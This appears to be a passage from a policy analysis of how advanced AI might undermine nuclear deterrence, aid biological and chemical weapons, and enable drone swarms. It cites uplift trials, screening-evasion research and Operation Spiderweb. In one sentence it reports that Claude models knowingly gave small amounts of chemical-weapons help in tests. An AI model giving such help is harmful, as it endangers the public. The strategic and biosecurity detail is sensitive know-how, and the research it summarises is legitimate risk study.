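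Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon, because a rival could deliver some by sea or smuggle them in. Fearon notes that huge quantities of illegal drugs cross borders despite great efforts to stop them, and suggests that a desperate state might hide small nuclear devices in its enemy's territory in advance. Pimpale considers the same tactic for an attacker and concludes that it would be hard to scale up, because each extra bomb adds to the risk of discovery. If each of ten hidden bombs had a 10% chance of discovery in a given year, the enemy would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. Hidden bombs also make an awkward deterrent, because they deter only enemies who know about them, and announcing them would start a search and perhaps a war.

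Fearon also relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that states could keep missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow. But lakes are so much smaller than oceans that an attacker with enough warheads could destroy the submarines without finding them. Using the destructive radius given earlier for a one-megaton depth charge, about 780 charges would cover Lake Baikal and just over 100 would cover Lake Qinghai, which is also only about 30 metres deep.

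### A strike that nobody can test

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion to Fearon, though with less confidence. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said that an attacker would need to be close to 100% certain of destroying submarines, launchers and silos all at once, without being able to test the attack. Lalwani added that to be sure it had found every weapon, an attacker would also have to be sure it had seen through every countermeasure.

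Some parts of the campaign are easier to test than this suggests. A state can fly its missiles, fire interceptors at targets and practise finding its own submarines. It could also check its tracking of a rival's submarines, without attacking them, by predicting when each would return to port. A year of correct predictions would be strong evidence that the tracking worked in peacetime.

Other parts would be hard to test. The attacker could not safely test hostile software on a rival's nuclear network, and Winter-Levy points out that a model of the network would be only as good as the attacker's limited knowledge of it. The attacker also could not find out how the rival's forces would behave once alerted, or which countermeasures they were saving for a war. Even if every part worked separately, the attacker would not know whether they would all work together in the same few minutes.

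AI might improve the simulations, but Fearon says it would be very hard to tell whether its forecasts were better or highly misleading, because there are no real disarming strikes to compare them with. Even if an AI system had an excellent record of forecasting elections and ordinary wars, a president would not know whether that record applied to a disarming strike.

How certain a leader must be of success before striking depends on what they expect to happen if they wait. Suppose a leader thinks the harm from a failed strike would be 99 times as large as the benefit of a successful one. If waiting would preserve peace, the strike makes sense only if its chance of success is above 99%. But if the leader believes there is a 20% chance that the rival will attack anyway and do the same harm as a failed strike, the threshold falls to about 79%. Fearon considers a planned attack in calm conditions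 unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. His argument about uncertainty is weakest in such a crisis, because waiting is no longer safe.

### Could the rival adapt in time?

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives one side an advantage faster than the other can adapt. So far, new weapons have arrived slowly enough for rivals to respond. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that both sides would have been strongly tempted to strike first if the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers.

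Nuclear forces change very slowly. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write that American defence planning has relied on weapons programmes and scientific progress moving at compatible speeds, and that AI will end this compatibility. They work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and they doubt that modifying existing systems could keep the United States ahead of an enemy with much faster science. The table compares their figures with Pimpale's estimates.

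| Change | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker builds a system for tracking submarines | 2–4 years | Pimpale |
| Attacker builds a shield against weakened retaliation | 3–5 years | Pimpale |
| Defender covers roads with netting and makes decoy launchers | A few months | Pimpale |
| Defender builds a new class of submarine using very advanced AI | 5–7 years at best | Pimpale |
| Defender makes modest changes to a warhead | Typically 10 years | Generous and colleagues |
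| United States builds its first Columbia-class submarine | 11 years (2020 to 2031) | Generous and colleagues |

A rival that had to replace its submarines would probably be too late. But Winter-Levy stresses that many countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. A rival could also send more of its existing submarines to sea. Arsenals can grow fairly quickly too. By the Pentagon estimates that Pimpale cites, China went from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2025. The attacker in his scenario would need about that long to build a shield.

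Fearon's argument therefore partly holds for a slow rival, as long as the rival has a varied force and makes better use of it. The argument is weaker for Britain, which has only a few submarines. Fearon concedes that a better first-strike capability is possible if the rival's forces do not change, and that the speed of the rival's response would depend on politics and organisation.

The attacker would also face delays. Pimpale accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up the work. Fearon adds that turning a good idea into a working weapon takes factories and thousands of small decisions that people and organisations disagree about.

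The current AI lead is also much shorter than these construction times. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would have equally good engineering AI before the United States had finished a fifth of a shield that took three years to build. Pimpale's case depends on the lead widening a great deal. He thinks it could, because better AI speeds up AI research and because governments might stop the movement of staff and ideas that now keeps companies close in capability.

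*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Pimpale's and Fearon's. It argues that a nuclear arsenal gives a state time, which is useful mainly if the state can develop or deploy advanced AI. China could use that time to strengthen its forces, so the United States probably couldn't disarm it. Russia has far more warheads but hardly any AI industry of its own, and might eventually decline without a war, as the Soviet Union did. This argument seems right about the long run, but it understates how much a state without leading AI can do with tunnels, decoys and more missiles. Russia might also be able to get good AI from China.

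Generous and colleagues suggest that the United States hedge by preparing a wide variety of weapons that it has developed but never deployed, and that do not share the weaknesses of its present forces. A breakthrough against submarines would then still leave it other ways to retaliate. They acknowledge that these preparations could set off a dangerous arms race.

### Could the attacker keep its preparations secret?

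Pimpale describes two ways to prepare. The attacker could hide its preparations until it struck, which would give the rival no reason to take countermeasures, but a single spy could ruin the plan. Or it could build its forces openly, hoping the rival would see that it could no longer retaliate and give in without a war. Building openly would give the rival years to respond.

Winter-Levy notes that some kinds of progress would be hard to see. Other governments would notice thousands of new interceptors or large numbers of new sensors in the ocean, but they might not find out if AI suddenly got much better at analysing intelligence that the United States already collects.

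This creates a dilemma for the attacker, because secrecy and a strong shield are hard to combine. If the rival again has 300 independent weapons and the attacker wants a 90% chance of escaping untouched, then without a shield each weapon can have at most about a 1 in 2,850 chance of surviving the strike. With a shield that stopped 90% of the surviving weapons, the limit would be 1 in 285. An attacker that gave up the shield to preserve secrecy would therefore need a strike ten times as thorough. The dilemma would ease if a state already had a large shield for some other stated purpose and then improved its software, because a rival could not observe the improvement.

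Secrecy also explains part of the disagreement between Pimpale and Fearon. Fearon's conclusion applies to states with "well-postured" forces, which are dispersed and hard to find. The easiest attack Pimpale describes is on a state that suspects nothing. But by his own account the attack would take months of preparation across several branches of the armed forces, and if the rival noticed, it would disperse its launchers and send its submarines to sea, making its forces the well-postured kind Fearon describes.

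### How many cities would a leader risk?

Pimpale lists the attacker's willingness to lose "a city or two" as one condition for success, and thinks authoritarian governments and states already at war might be more willing. Winter-Levy says nuclear specialists have long disagreed about the value of destroying only some of an enemy's weapons. Most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little value, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation", because it considers losing two cities very different from losing twenty.

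The difference greatly affects how good the attack must be. For the same 300 weapons, the next table shows what it would take to have a 90% chance of staying within a given limit.

| Nuclear explosions the leader would accept | Average number that can arrive | Chance that one weapon arrives | Share that the strike and the shield must each stop, if equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | about 1 in 2,850 | 98% |
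| Up to 2 | 1.1 | about 1 in 270 | 94% |
| Up to 5 | 3.2 | about 1 in 95 | 90% |

A leader willing to lose two cities could attack even if about ten times as many weapons would get through. The AI lead needed to disarm a rival therefore depends on how much loss the attacker will accept. In a comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author similarly argues that a government that cares less about its civilians could act on a much smaller lead.

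However, the table assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently, but a submarine's warheads are all lost or saved together. Accepting some damage therefore helps an attacker much more against silos and trucks than against submarines.

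## Biological and chemical weapons designed with AI

A state that could no longer rely on its nuclear weapons might look for another way to threaten its enemies. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins from living things, while chemical weapons use manufactured poisons. Both are weapons of mass destruction, and both can be delivered without missiles. Groups far too small to build a nuclear bomb can make some of them. AI could help governments design more dangerous versions, or help people with little training make existing ones.

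### From a list of molecules to working viruses

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to search for new medicines, reported that similar software could also search for poisons. Their drug-design model generated 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in six hours, but the researchers did not make any of them.

When an AI model lists toxic molecules, it only predicts that they are toxic, and it may be wrong. To turn one into a weapon, chemists would still have to find a way to make it, obtain ingredients that governments control, produce a large amount without poisoning themselves, and then store and spread it. Governments that wanted chemical weapons in the past already knew of extremely toxic substances, so a shortage of candidates never held them back. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 would also cover a new molecule, because it bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon.

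Biological design has gone further, because scientists have built and tested some of the designs. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, calls this kind of work the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome, and stresses that the virus infects bacteria, not people. Such a virus is safer and also easier to test, because a laboratory can quickly see whether it kills bacteria in a dish, while finding out how well a new human virus spreads would require infecting people.

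AI can also design new proteins, a class of molecules that includes many medicines and some toxins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these designs often don't work as intended, so designers still have to test them in a laboratory. AI agents can speed up the search for working designs by automating the cycle of designing and testing.

Companies that make synthetic DNA to order usually screen orders for anything dangerous. In 2025 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. The team warned the makers of the programs before publishing, which gave them time to fix the weakness. The updated programs caught on average about 97% of the redesigned proteins that were most likely to still work. The team did the whole study on computers,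 so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful.

### How much AI helps novices

The largest public test of AI in a real biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

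Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). However, more people in the AI group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but its results make a very large one unlikely for novices using the models of that time.

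One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that people can't get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. However, SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may already give better advice, but that will help less if the main problem was a lack of practice.

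AI makes a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, or about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate because it uses a ratio of odds.

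Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that in one of these tests, which asks how to fix failed virology experiments, novices with AI scored 28%. Experts who had answered parts of the test averaged 22%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices would have done better if they had copied a good model's answers. They struggled partly with knowing what to ask and what to believe, which also limits how much a badly informed criminal could get from the same model.

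### How much AI helps experts

People who already know biology may gain more from AI, because they can recognise a bad answer. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on planning a biological threat. Access to AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic with 33 biologists, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference, though even the best plans were not fully workable. Both studies tested planning on paper, and there seems to be no public trial of whether AI helps experts in the laboratory.

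AI agents can now also do some of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested them on tasks that combine biology with programming, and found that the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. An older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble pieces of DNA. In another project, GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. Robots could eventually remove much of the need for manual laboratory skills, but the owners of robotic laboratories can check what customers want to make.

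GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that agents let less skilled people run specialised design software and let experts try far more designs than before. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that an agent combined with such software may have abilities that testers miss when they examine the two separately.

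### Why small improvements may matter

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an amateur would probably fail even with substantial help, because making a biological weapon takes many steps and all of them have to work. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%.

The next table extends this example to a case where AI raises the chance of success to 90% on three of the seven steps and doesn't help with the rest.

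| Chance of success at each step without AI | Chance that the whole effort succeeds without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (novice) | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 14,000 |
| 50% (some training) | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| 80% (expert) | 21% | 30% |

The novice gains most in relative terms but still almost certainly fails. People with some training are more worrying, because there are many of them and AI makes each about six times as likely to succeed. If 100 such groups made an attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 54% to 99%. The example also allows only one try at each step. A patient group with a 50% chance at each step would have a 13% chance of overall success even without AI if it could try every step twice. Olvera's argument is therefore strongest for isolated amateurs who have little time or money.

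Few people want to attempt a biological attack. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. The people who want to kill on a large scale have rarely had the skill to do it with biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give some of them that skill.

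### How developers rate the risk

The leading American developers began treating the risk as serious in 2025. OpenAI classed GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" in biology, meaning they might make existing routes to severe harm easier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning under the company's own rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these were precautions, as OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models were dangerous but could not rule it out.

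Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic has tightened its restrictions because its current models are better at complex science. Anthropic said in September 2026 that the models it tested the year before could not meaningfully help with dangerous biological research. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have studied chemical risks less than biological ones.

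The safety report gives no single rating of its own, but says that AI matches or exceeds experts on many tests of relevant knowledge and that its effect on the real risk remains very uncertain. Researchers can't legally or safely ask people to build a weapon, so they rely on harmless substitutes. In April 2026, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that AI was lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The Stanford biologist Drew Endy thinks today's chatbots have had a fairly limited effect and worries more about models trained directly on biological data, according to a summary by the Greek outlet enikos.gr of a New York Times analysis.

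Nobody has publicly documented an AI agent starting a weapons project by itself, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out. The known concern is people who use AI as a tool.

### Safeguards on models and DNA orders

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters to check questions and answers. They also ban accounts and limit access to some biological tools. These measures have improved but are still imperfect, and they apply mainly to large commercial models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 specialised biological tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. Many of these tools are free to download, and their developers cannot recall copies already downloaded.

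Someone refused by one AI model can turn to another with weaker safeguards, so checks are also needed at the point where a design becomes a physical substance. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when an order resembles something dangerous, DNA suppliers that screen orders look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Gammack's own company does this, but these checks have mostly been voluntary for American suppliers, and one that skips them may win business from those that don't. He adds that comparing orders with known dangers will work less well as AI produces sequences unlike anything in nature.

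American policy is moving in the direction he wants. On 13 October 2026 a federal standard began to require suppliers to judge what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Less than two weeks earlier, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued the promised guidance on how to do this. A Senate bill from January would require screening of orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

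### Why states have rarely used these weapons

Governments have had the expertise to make chemical and biological weapons for most of a century. Both sides used chemical weapons on a large scale in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks but did not use them against one another in battle. Japan used chemical and biological weapons in China. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, when Iran could do little to respond in kind. States have mostly used these weapons against opponents that could not retaliate with similar weapons.

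Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, finds no agreement on why biological weapons have seen so little military use. Fear of retaliation is one of several explanations. Another is blowback, because a contagious disease could spread to the attacker's own people or allies. Disease also takes days or weeks to develop, which makes it nearly useless for stopping an advancing army. Commanders can't predict how many people a disease would affect, and chemical weapons depend heavily on the wind and on whether the enemy has masks.

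States that violate the treaties also risk political consequences, but the treaties differ greatly in strength. Inspectors enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

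### Which of these obstacles AI might weaken

AI could do most to reduce the fear of blowback. If it made vaccine development much faster, a state might prepare a vaccine for its own people before releasing a disease that nobody else could treat. But the protection would have large gaps. If the state vaccinated 90% of its population and the vaccine worked for 95% of recipients, about 14.5% would still be vulnerable, or some 200 million people in a country of 1.4 billion. Widespread immunity would slow the spread among them, but the virus could mutate abroad and return in a form that the vaccine did not stop.

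Vaccinating a whole country is also hard to hide. A rival that obtained one dose could study what it protected against and perhaps make its own. A ruthless government might vaccinate only its leaders and soldiers, which would be easier to conceal but would leave everyone else exposed to the epidemic. Fearon also considers a disease that affects only certain populations, but thinks human genetic variety and the complexity of the immune system would make this hard to achieve.

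AI would do less to shorten the delay before a disease makes people ill. Missile crews need only minutes to carry out an order to fire, so a disease that took a week to take effect could not disarm a nuclear power. Submarine crews on patrol, isolated for months, might be among the last people to catch it. Biological weapons therefore would not give a state immunity from nuclear strikes, however deadly AI makes them.

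Better simulations could make the effects more predictable. But an attacker would have no data on how a new disease spreads among people, and could get it only by starting an outbreak. Anyone planning a disarming strike faces the same difficulty.

Deterrence by retaliation works only if the victim can tell who attacked. If a leader believes the harm from retaliation would be 100 times the gain from an attack, attacking makes sense only if the chance of being identified is below 1%. Investigators may struggle to identify the attacker. In 2001 someone posted contaminated letters in the United States that killed five people, and the FBI took almost seven years to name its main suspect, a scientist at an American military laboratory. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that AI could design threats that present tracing methods would miss, but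 that it could also improve those methods. An attacker would not know whether investigators could trace the weapon. A government might also mistake a natural epidemic for an attack and blame another country, and AI would make such an accusation more believable by making new diseases easier to create.

### Why secret weapons deter poorly

A biological weapon, like a nuclear device hidden in an enemy's territory, deters only an enemy that knows about it. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq secretly filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that commanders had authority to use these weapons if a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad. Iraq did not admit that it had biological weapons until 1995, so this order did not deter its enemies in 1991. The Soviet programme had the same weakness. It employed tens of thousands of people, but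 Western governments did not learn its size until scientists defected around the end of the Cold War.

An owner that announced the weapon would also be admitting that it had broken a treaty, and its rivals would start work on vaccines and treatments. A disease may lose much of its power once the enemy knows what it is, whereas a nuclear warhead is just as destructive after the enemy learns its design. The owner could reveal that it had a weapon but not which one. Its rivals might then suspect a bluff, and the owner could not prove them wrong with a harmless test, as a nuclear power can by setting off a warhead underground.

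### A substitute for lost nuclear weapons

If an AI lead allowed one state to destroy most of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike and intercept the rest, the rival might still want biological weapons, despite their faults. It could keep small amounts in many places, and the attacker's ability to find silos and submarines would not particularly help it find laboratories. A leader who wanted only to deter conquest might also be satisfied with retaliation that took months.

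Countries have tried to deter nuclear-armed enemies with chemical weapons before, with poor results. Syria built up a chemical arsenal partly to balance Israel's nuclear weapons, but Israel still bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013 when the United States threatened air strikes. Iraq openly threatened Israel with chemical weapons in 1990, and the American-led coalition still attacked Iraq in January 1991. These weapons may have discouraged an invasion of Syria, but they did not prevent attacks on either country. A contagious disease could kill far more people than a chemical attack, so it may be a stronger deterrent than these cases suggest.

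This substitute for nuclear weapons would also be weakest against the state it was meant to deter. A state whose AI was good enough to defeat nuclear weapons would probably also lead in detecting diseases and developing vaccines. An epidemic could still do enormous damage before that state could manufacture and distribute the vaccines. But the disarmed state would have to expect a nuclear response that it could no longer answer. Its threat would be believable mainly when its government already expected to be destroyed, so the threat might protect the regime from invasion but not stop the stronger state from demanding smaller concessions.

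Other substitutes look better to the weaker state. The nuclear torpedoes that Russia is building, or the hidden nuclear devices that Fearon describes, would not infect their owner's population, and nobody doubts that a nuclear explosion would work. A state with nuclear material would therefore probably look for new ways to deliver it before turning to disease, though a state without any would have fewer choices.

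Even so, the possibility should make a stronger state more cautious about removing a rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival might replace well-guarded, centrally controlled weapons with contagious agents kept in dozens of laboratories, where an accident or a disloyal employee could release them.

### Small groups or governments?

Fearon worries more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about governments. A government has territory and leaders that an enemy can strike, and it has to think about its own population. A group that wants mass death may have no such concerns. Fearon writes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly infectious disease, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

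History gives mixed support to this fear. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. AI might have helped it avoid some of its mistakes. However, the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the AI of 2025 would not have made up for a lack of scientists.

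Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for defence against these weapons, puts more weight on governments and says that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons. He also reviewed the biology cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and called them examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. The report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of the biology cases, according to Volz, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more harmful, and Anthropic could tell that the work would take place at a military institute.

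Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. The company said it could not determine whether the research was legitimate, since similar work can lead to vaccines, but it concluded from the secrecy and the military connection that the risk was too great to accept. The cases are good evidence that trained scientists hide their work so they can use leading models, but weaker evidence that a government was building a weapon.

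For now, the studies of AI assistance lend some support to Weber's concern. Trained teams with laboratories gain more from AI than novices do, and governments have the most trained people and laboratories. But governments also have the strongest reasons not to use the weapons they make. The most dangerous people may be those with more skill or support than novices but fewer reasons for restraint than governments. Examples are an employee of a state laboratory who acts alone, as the FBI concluded had happened in the 2001 anthrax attacks, or an armed group with a government's quiet support. A larger state programme would increase this danger even if the government never intended to use its weapons, because it would train more people and store more material.

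The two views lead to different policies towards rivals. If small groups are the main danger, the United States and China have a common interest in stopping them, because an epidemic that began in either country could soon reach the other. Fearon compares this to how Washington and Moscow came to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that every state has an interest in limiting terrorists' access to such capabilities. If state programmes are the main danger, the other government is part of the threat, and sharing knowledge with its scientists could help it prepare an attack. Weber wants to restrict the most capable biological AI to trusted researchers, partly to keep it from those three countries. That would do little to slow China if its own models were nearly as good.

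Verification is difficult under either view. Fearon cites the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same laboratory can make medicines or weapons, so inspectors would have to look closely enough to expose commercial and military secrets. Governments could more easily agree on rules for DNA suppliers, because inspectors would check private companies, not military laboratories. Such rules would hinder small groups but not a government that makes its own DNA. Faster vaccine development, better ventilation and earlier detection of outbreaks would help against attacks by either. If rivals agreed in advance to share new vaccines, they would also have less reason to fear that only one side would have one.

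## Drone swarms and weapons not yet invented

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but in 2025 it destroyed part of Russia's nuclear force with small drones. The attack is the best recent evidence of what a weaker state can do to a nuclear arsenal with cheap equipment. AI could make such drones far more numerous and autonomous, and some writers expect AI to lead to weapons that nobody can yet describe.

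### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched drones from trucks near air bases deep inside Russia. The SBU had spent a year and a half preparing the operation, called Spiderweb, which reportedly used 117 drones (Kyiv Independent, *Destroyed Russian bombers seen in first satellite images after Ukrainian drone strike*, 2025). The targets included Tu-95MS bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles, and shorter-range Tu-22M3s.

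Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire, and a deputy foreign minister said Russia would repair the damaged ones. Ukraine claimed far greater losses. Estimates based on satellite images and drone video fall in between, including those in Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025), TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*.

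| Source of the estimate | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Ukraine's first claim | 41 hit |
| Ukraine's later claim | At least 13 destroyed |
| American officials | About 10 destroyed |
| Liang | 12 destroyed: seven Tu-95MS, four Tu-22M3 and a transport plane |
| TWZ | 10 bombers destroyed, more likely 11 |
| The Insider | 15 destroyed in satellite images, up to 23 in drone footage |

Seven Tu-95MS bombers would be about 13% of the 52 that the Federation of American Scientists estimated Russia had, though that figure is very uncertain. Russia can't replace them, because production ended decades ago.

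AI played a limited part. The SBU said human operators worked alongside AI, and that some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route under AI control, then exploded when they reached a designated target. TWZ could not confirm this. If it is true, jamming the radio link, a common defence, would not have stopped those drones.

Russia cleared away wreckage and moved aircraft around, and TWZ expected it to spread its bombers over more bases, which would make them less useful against Ukraine. A few days later, Russia fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Ukrainian cities. Its published doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack on military sites would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, but it did not use nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would react to a more damaging attack, because Russia still had its silos, submarines and most of its bombers, and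 some of the bombers Ukraine hit were carrying conventional missiles to use against Ukraine.

The head of the US Air Force, General David Allvin, said afterwards that Americans might wonder what they would do if attacked the same way. Bombers parked in the open are the easiest nuclear weapons to destroy. A small drone can't break through the lid of a silo or reach a submerged submarine. Mobile launchers in garrison are more exposed, at least when outside their garages.

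Ukraine used roughly ten drones for each aircraft it destroyed. If each drone had a 10% chance of disabling a parked launcher, 1,000 drones, ten per launcher, would disable about 65 of a rival's 100 launchers. For a 90% chance of disabling all 100, the attacker would need about 6,600 drones, more than fifty times as many as Ukraine used, and would have to hide them inside the rival's territory. Attacks like Spiderweb can therefore wear down a nuclear force cheaply but are a poor way to disarm one.

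### When a drone swarm becomes a weapon of mass destruction

Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) defines a swarm as a group of drones that communicate and adjust their behaviour to one another without human direction. There is no sign that Ukraine's drones met this definition.

He then asks what separates weapons of mass destruction from conventional ones. A large swarm can do harm on a similar scale to weapons of mass destruction, because its owner can keep adding drones, but it kills with ordinary explosives and bullets. He settles the question by whether the weapon can spare civilians. A swarm under close human control can, but he thought software would be unable to reliably tell a rifle from a rake or recognise that a soldier was wounded. He therefore counts only armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves as weapons of mass destruction.

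Autonomous weapons could let a small group kill on a scale that once required an army. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Kallenborn quotes, says of them that "you can launch as many as you want". An army with enough artillery can also destroy a city, which weakens the argument from scale, but it needs thousands of soldiers willing to fire the guns.

The test about sparing civilians may not last either. Kallenborn cites a roboticist's 2012 prediction that machines might have some limited ability to tell targets apart within 50 years, and AI has improved much faster than that. A swarm that could recognise soldiers could spare civilians, but it could also hunt particular civilians, and Kallenborn warns that a government might program one to select victims by visible ethnic features. Better recognition would take a swarm out of his category while making it more useful for genocide. The United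 Nations definition avoids this problem because its only criterion for future weapons is how destructive they are.

Classifying autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have legal consequences, because treaties ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit without defining them. Kallenborn argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that applying these bans to autonomous swarms could also reduce the danger to missile submarines. Inspectors would struggle to enforce the bans, because whether a swarm waits for human permission depends mostly on its software.

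### How close such swarms are

The large drone flights that Kallenborn cites in his essay, Intel's 100 drones in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, were light displays in which the drones followed programmed paths, so they are not evidence of large swarms as he defines them. Real swarms used in combat have been much smaller. By 2025, Ukrainian units were using software that let a few drones, typically three, decide among themselves when each would strike.

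Choussat (2026) nevertheless thinks few barriers remain to using drones for mass killing. Drones can already fly through buildings and follow people, and attacking civilians takes less skill than attacking protected military targets. Coordination may also matter less than Kallenborn's definition implies. If 10,000 drones each picked one of 10,000 vehicles at random, without communicating, they would attack about 63% of the vehicles. Perfect coordination would raise that to 100%, but an army gains much more from no longer needing a pilot for every drone.

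*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. It mistakenly gives a drone measuring 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres a volume of 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. With the correct volume, drones for 8 billion people would fill almost the entire hangar. Getting the drones to their victims is harder than storing them, because drones that small can carry only enough energy for a short flight.

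According to the same paper, swarms are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. Kallenborn gives more weight to defences such as nets, jamming, microwaves and machine guns, and cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems already on the market. Both could be right, because a government can afford to protect its bases and leaders but would find it much harder to protect every street.

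This difference is also why Kallenborn thinks swarms would kill civilians effectively but deter poorly. A deterrent has to work reliably against an enemy who has prepared for it, and defences against drones can be as simple as a net, while no defence against a nuclear explosion is that simple. A state that had lost its nuclear deterrent would also need to get its drones within range of the enemy's cities. It could hide them there in advance, but like a hidden nuclear device, they would deter only if the enemy knew about them.

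Small groups might find swarms more attractive. A reader of *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* doubted that anyone would ever be able to buy killer swarms online. The author replied that bombs aren't sold openly either, but mass production has made them cheap and common, and armed groups smuggle them.

### Wonder weapons

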